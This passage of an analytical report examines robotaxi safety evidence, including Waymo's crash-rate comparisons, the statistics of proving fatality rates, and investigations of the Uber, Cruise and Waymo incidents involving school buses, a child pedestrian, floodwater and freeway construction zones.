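Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of those that remain. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so the table does not show how often its cars were hit from behind rather than hitting the vehicle ahead. In some of the crashes where a robotaxi was hit from behind, it may have stopped unexpectedly.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, a reduction of 55, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Because these crashes are so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between about 85% and 99%.

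### Choosing the human benchmark

Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower.

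The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is a suitable benchmark for judging what happens when robotaxis replace typical driving, but it is too lenient for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing its crash rate with that of taxis or human ride-hailing.

The average for human drivers also includes old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that such comparisons mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. But these systems mostly prevent a car from hitting the one in front, which is where Waymo's advantage is smallest. A study by Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in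 general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains only a little of the difference.

Waymo's authorship is a reason to treat the results with caution, but not to dismiss them. Its methods have passed peer review, and it publishes the data behind the page, including ID numbers for crash reports it must file with NHTSA. An outside analysis is still valuable, because a company that chooses which outcomes to measure and which benchmarks to use can favour itself without misreporting anything.

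For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% below the rate for human drivers. If twice as many of Waymo's crashes should have counted, the reduction would be 37%.

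The two analyses found similar reductions in injury crashes, 81% for IIHS and 82% for Waymo, but their results for individual cities differ more. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The analyses cover different periods and types of crash, and Waymo's weighting towards riskier streets may matter more in San Francisco than elsewhere. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers, but from a small sample.

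Even the IIHS study relies on Waymo for its mileage data. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not how far they drive, and IIHS says only Waymo provides its driverless mileage. Zoox and Tesla also claim to be safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times, but outsiders cannot check this. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles. Their crash rate would be more than twice the human rate if they had driven one million miles, but a quarter of it if they had driven ten million. California's new rules require data on miles travelled, which should make these claims easier to check, at least in that state.

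Crash counts also miss dangerous or disruptive behaviour that does not cause a crash. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, believes summary dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The freeway restriction supports his point. Waymo says the construction-zone encounters on US 101 that prompted it caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways because its mileage there is still limited.

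### Three hundred million miles without a death

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure. Suppose people cause one death per 100 million miles. If a robotaxi had the same rate r, the probability that it would drive m miles without a death would be:

P(no deaths) = e^(−r·m)

If human driving leads to about one death per 100 million miles, a robotaxi needs to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse than people. Over that distance, a car with the human death rate would be expected to have about three deaths, and the probability of it having none would be about 5%. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that 275 million miles would be needed.

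One death raises the required distance from 300 million miles to about 474 million, and two raise it to about 630 million. Many safer systems would fail this test by chance. A car twice as safe as human drivers has a 22% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, according to Kalra and Paddock.

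Waymo's 271.3 million miles are therefore not enough, even with a perfect record, as the company acknowledges. Waymo also does not report deaths separately. The rate of one death per 100 million miles is an average over all kinds of roads, so it may not be the right comparison for a fleet that has driven mostly in cities.

Serious injuries are easier to study than deaths because human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, roughly twenty times the assumed death rate. About 14 million miles without one would be enough for the same test. But a low injury rate doesn't necessarily mean a proportionally low death rate. A self-driving car might brake early for everything it detects and not at all for the rare thing it misses. It would then have few crashes, but some of them would be at full speed.

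### Old miles and new software

Waymo adds up miles from many versions of its software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that every update should reset the count, but then no version would reach 300 million miles. Ignoring updates, however, could let a company use a good record from earlier versions to justify releasing a dangerous change.

Most of Waymo's miles are recent. IIHS counted about 50 million up to the end of 2024, so more than 80% of the total came later. Waymo says researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, as in studies of emergency braking from several manufacturers. The company evaluates each new version by other means before release, and uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

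This seems reasonable for small changes on familiar streets, but less convincing when the company enters a new setting. The process that produced a good record in cities also approved the freeway service, first in 2025 and again after the pause in 2026. The DMV later called that service an "imminent hazard to public safety".

New miles can also expose a bad update if it causes a common enough kind of crash. Suppose an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes. Over the next 10 million miles, the fleet would have about 13 such crashes instead of 7. If engineers raised an alarm at 12 or more, they would catch the problem about 69% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. Waymo's total grew by 50 million miles between its last two reports, so 10 million would not take long. A doubled rate of serious-injury crashes would stay hidden, because it would mean only about 0.2 crashes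 in 10 million miles. Simulation and review before release have to prevent such errors.

### Releasing early or waiting

If self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers, delaying their use leads to avoidable deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing a system only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much better one. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports that Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who analysed Waymo's data, sees a public health breakthrough.

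Suppose robotaxis could replace human trips that cause 1,000 injury crashes a year. A system 10% safer than human drivers would prevent 100 of those crashes each year. If a city instead waited five years for a system 80% safer than human drivers, 500 crashes would happen that the early system could have prevented. The city would gain nothing by waiting if the early system could have improved just as quickly on the road.

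Early release can look worthwhile even if the car is slightly worse than human drivers at first. If human drivers would have 1,000 crashes a year, a car that is 10% worse would add 100 in its first year. If that year's experience brought the 80% safer system forward by six months, it would prevent 400 crashes later. The main moral objection, which remains even if total crashes fall, is that the people in the 100 extra crashes would mostly not be the ones spared the 400, and many of them would never have chosen to take part.

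The calculation also assumes that somebody knows how safe the car is. Estimating a rate of injury crashes to within 10% takes about 384 crashes, which at the human rate means roughly 100 million miles of driving. Before launch, a company's cars cannot have covered that distance without a human driver, so the company cannot tell from their crashes whether they are 10% safer than people or 10% less safe. The arguments for releasing a slightly safer car therefore depend on knowledge that companies mostly gain after release.

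How much robotaxis improve safety also depends on which trips they replace. At Waymo's reported rates, the number of injury crashes falls only if more than about 18% of its miles replace average human driving. The rest could be trips people would otherwise have made by train or not at all, or miles the car drives empty between passengers. Waymo's share is probably above 18%, since its service resembles ordinary ride-hailing, but the 841 injury crashes it claims to have avoided are an upper estimate if some of its miles don't replace human driving.

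Public reaction can also make an early release do more harm than good. If a serious early failure led to a two-year ban on cars that would have prevented 800 crashes a year, the ban would result in 1,600 additional crashes, far more than the early release was likely to prevent. A company that wants to save lives therefore has its own reason to wait until it has good evidence that its cars are safe.

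Waymo's present record in cities weakens the objection about consent, because people outside its cars also seem to benefit. Pedestrians already live with the risk from human drivers without having agreed to it, and 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians is a large improvement for them. But an average can improve while one group becomes worse off. Road workers in a closed freeway lane gain little from safer city junctions, and the DMV was worried about them. Its restriction addressed the risk to these workers while Waymo's service on city streets continued.

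## Investigations of crashes and violations

After a serious failure, investigators can often work out what the car detected, what its software did next and who could have stepped in. In the United States, two federal agencies conduct most of these investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of accidents and makes recommendations it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, looks for defects and can demand a recall. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a formal defect notice and a software update, without taking the cars to a garage.

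### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car had been driving itself at about 44 mph in a road test with a safety driver, the first stage of use.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the Uber car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 m away, roughly four times the distance the car needed to stop. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber also had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings.

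The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed from about 39 mph to about 17 mph. But Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. They relied on the safety driver to act during that second, but the car gave her no warning until that second had passed. She had been watching a video on her phone and braked only after the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep it from interfering with the test software.

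The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Its managers were therefore doing less to keep the driver attentive, even though its engineers had made the software depend more on the driver's attention.

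Uber stopped road tests for about nine months. When it resumed, it put two people in each car again, dropped the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It agreed to sell its self-driving unit in 2020. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was carrying paying passengers without safety drivers. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the lane, a safeguard Cruise had designed for minor collisions. This manoeuvre dragged her about 20 feet under the car and injured her severely.

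The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later because it considered the cars a danger and found that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise's staff had not told officials plainly that the car had dragged the woman. The company recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after such a crash. Its chief executive resigned, and the company later paid a criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise might have survived the software error, which it could correct within weeks, but regulators had less reason to believe its account of the correction.

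### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule while in full commercial service. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. The car approached from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near children who were getting off.

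Atlanta's schools reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses from May to 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin school district listed 19 in a letter that month. In one of them, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). Nobody was hurt.

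Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file with the regulator, NHTSA. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. The software could now classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to make room. Waymo maintains that the older feature had not caused this behaviour before. The fault came from the combination of the two, so engineers could have tested either one alone without finding it.

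Waymo recorded the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, when the release was still under way. A gradual release protects the public from a bad update but leaves some cars running the old software for longer. The fleet drove about two million miles a week during the eight weeks from the first known event to the end of the release.

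The formal recall of 3,067 vehicles followed on 10 December. All of them already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove. It put Waymo's explanation and the date of its fix on record, where NHTSA could later check both.

The explanation may never have covered every incident. If any of Atlanta's incidents happened before the August release, something else caused them. The 12 citations also account for fewer than half of the 25 incidents in the two cities, although some incidents may not have led to a citation.

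### After the fix

Waymo's chief safety officer told reporters that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)). The Austin district disagreed, having counted at least five violations after Waymo first told it of a software fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, though some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) dates the district's 20th case to 1 December, two weeks after the release was complete, so a delayed update cannot explain it.

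The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined, and the district's police chief said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (Wilkins, in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). A temporary limit would have protected children while Waymo found out whether the fix worked, though it would have been expensive because it covered eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo has since imposed such limits quickly in other cases.

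A different safeguard failed on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB has not yet established why the employee was wrong.

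The software had acted correctly until it requested help. Waymo could reduce this risk by requiring answers from at least two people before a car passes a possible school bus. The car might sometimes wait an extra minute or so unnecessarily, but a wrong decision to go could kill a child.

Six vehicles passed the bus that morning: one Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo's claim to do better than human drivers could therefore be true even if its cars keep breaking the law. Another incident two days later involved a bus on a special-needs route. The district had counted 23 incidents when the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January (Education Week (2026)).

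### Whether the update worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query, which is still open, examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate. NHTSA found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the software fix. The agency has kept the total confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, whose author read the filing. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

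The meaning of "most" depends on when NHTSA stopped counting incidents. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If the count runs to November 2026, it includes about 50 weeks after the fix, and about 85% of the incidents would fall in that period if the weekly rate had not changed. A bare majority would then mean the rate had fallen by about 80%. But NHTSA had asked Waymo for its records by 20 January 2026. If the count ends on that date, the periods before and after the fix are about equally long, and a majority after the fix would mean the fix had not measurably reduced the rate.

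Austin's own numbers suggest some improvement. The district recorded 19 incidents in roughly the first 14 weeks of the school year, then four in the next nine weeks, which included the winter holidays. The weekly rate fell from about 1.4 to about 0.4.

Waymo's claim about citations does not rule out violations, because the first event that the company traced to the fault did not lead to a citation. Schools close for the summer, but March to November still includes about 20 weeks of term, and at 0.4 violations a week one would expect eight. If Austin's buses were recording as before and produced no citations in that time, luck is an unlikely explanation.

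The November update probably removed one cause, while others remained and took Waymo several more months to deal with. Parents and police care whether cars pass stopped school buses, but an update fixes only the causes that engineers have found, and there can be several. A shield could cover them all by keeping the car still until the stop arm has retracted, but only if the car recognises the arm. In January, the car had to send a person a query about whether the bus's signals were active.

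The case also shows that a company can learn little from the first few days without a violation after a fix. If the update had done nothing and violations had continued at Austin's original rate, there would still have been a 6% chance of two weeks without one, and a 0.4% chance of four. A company could wait four weeks before declaring a problem solved, at least where violations are this frequent.

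In November 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive called the Atlanta incident an "edge case" (Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The car took an odd route around the bus, but stopped school buses are common in American cities.

### A child hit in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in commercial service hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue, went between it and the SUV ahead, and ran across the road. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

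The car then stayed in its lane. A remote assistance employee called emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road. This was safer than Cruise's automatic pullover because a person had a chance to find out where the girl was before the car moved.

Waymo said in a public statement that the car had slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. The comparison is believable because, if both brake at 8 m/s², the human would only have to start braking about a quarter of a second later than the car did to hit her at that speed.

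However, the model starts the human driver at 17 mph too, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly. Over a given distance, a given rate of braking removes the same amount from the square of the speed. The highest speed from which the car could have stopped before reaching the girl is therefore:

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Based on Waymo's rounded figures, a car traveling at 15 mph that began to brake at the same point would have stopped just short of her.

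This is a judgement in hindsight. If the girl had run out a metre closer to the car, 15 mph would also have been too fast. The speed of 17 mph doesn't show that the car had broken the lower limit either, since it could easily have gained 2 mph in 40 feet. But driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds per 100 m, which is a small delay to accept on a street where children are arriving for school.

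NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo car showed appropriate caution before it struck a child near a school. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA's inquiry and the NTSB's are both open. The emergency braking appears to have worked, so any failure lies in the car's choice of speed beforehand. None of the recalls Waymo has filed since then concerns this crash.

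### Floodwater

Waymo's driverless service had two other problems in conditions its software could not handle. In one, on 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross on a 40 mph road, but slowed down and drove in instead of stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The error was in the car's response, not its sensors. Slowing without stopping is often sensible on a fast road, but driving into deep water can cause a loss of control.

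Waymo restricted its service the same day, keeping cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It also temporarily suspended service in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics. In May it recalled 3,791 vehicles, using the restrictions as an interim remedy while it developed a permanent one. The restrictions apparently did not solve the problem, since Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

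Such a limit takes effect within hours and needs no new driving software, but the car learns nothing from it. It also depends on someone predicting where the water will be.

### Closed motorway lanes

The motorway cases followed a similar course but involved more rounds of correction. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the entry ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was in progress. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

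Better information about planned closures did not prevent the May incidents, in which cones marked the closed lanes. Waymo stopped motorway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software between 16 and 29 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming motorway driving on 25 June, before every car had the update, though passengers reportedly had to wait until late July for motorway trips.

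Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed the conditions for motorway driving on 6 November, but three days later three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones. There were therefore 11 incidents in under six weeks, compared with 13 over about the same length of time in the spring. Without the number of miles driven, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June software helped.

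On 6 November, a Waymo car also tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco motorway, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter). California imposed its motorway ban five days later. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision, but a passenger in a May incident recalled thinking that he and his fiancée would die in the car. Waymo gave him three free rides, which he was not sure he would use (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

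When Waymo opened the service to the public in November 2025, one of its engineering directors named construction and police activity among the things that change on motorways, Baron reported. A year later, these were the grounds for the ban. Waymo knew about these kinds of hazard, but it evidently lacked enough examples of them, or a good enough test of whether its cars could cope.

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed motorway lanes, and Waymo is still developing a permanent remedy (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The other follows a crash in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The car obeyed the officer's signal to stop, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the software did not keep the instruction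 in force. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Like Uber's software in 2018, Waymo's software lost information that it had collected and still needed. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

### Inquiries still open

In September 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes. The agency is reviewing the petition but has not decided whether to grant it, so it has not yet opened a defect investigation into the claims. It did open an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin (Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving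 on freeways* (2026)).

The table gives the position in late November 2026.

| Subject | Agency | Opened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars passing school buses in Austin | NTSB | 23 January 2026 | Open |
| Child hit by a Waymo car in Santa Monica | NTSB | Early 2026 | Open |
| Child hit by a Waymo car in Santa Monica | NHTSA | 28 January 2026 | Open |
| Tesla robotaxis in school zones | NHTSA | 9 October 2026 | Petition under review |
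| Waymo's school-bus remedy | NHTSA | 6 November 2026 | Open |
| Tesla Cybercab | NHTSA | Day after its Austin launch | Open |

NHTSA closed its first school-bus inquiry because the recall query replaced it. The agency can also close an inquiry after a company changes its software. Baron reported that it did so with a Waymo inquiry it had opened in May 2024 after 22 reports, including 17 collisions. The recall query gives regulators a reason to check the results of such changes before they close a case.

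### Causes without rates

Investigators can establish why a car passed a stopped bus, but not how often the fleet's cars do so. Suppose they know of five violations in a month. The fleet failed once in 2,000 encounters if it met 10,000 stopped buses, but once in 20 if it met only 100. NHTSA's public documents on the bus cases do not give the number of encounters. Crash rates do not reflect the violations in those cases, because none of them caused a crash.

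The known cases are also a poor sample of all failures. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and a district without them would report far fewer violations by the same cars. NHTSA opened its first bus inquiry because of a media report, and the petition against Tesla relies on videos from social media. A mistake on an empty street at night is much less likely to prompt an inquiry.

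Much of the published explanation comes from the companies. Waymo explained the causes in its own recall reports. It had the data, but it also had an interest in describing each fault as narrow and already corrected. The NTSB's findings will be more independent, but the agency took about 20 months to finish its report on the Uber crash. Waymo may have replaced its software many times before the NTSB explains the events of January 2026.

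Investigators also start from cases that went wrong. The NTSB is studying the Waymo car that passed a bus in Austin on 12 January, but not the five other drivers who did the same, or the Waymo cars that stopped and waited for buses that morning.
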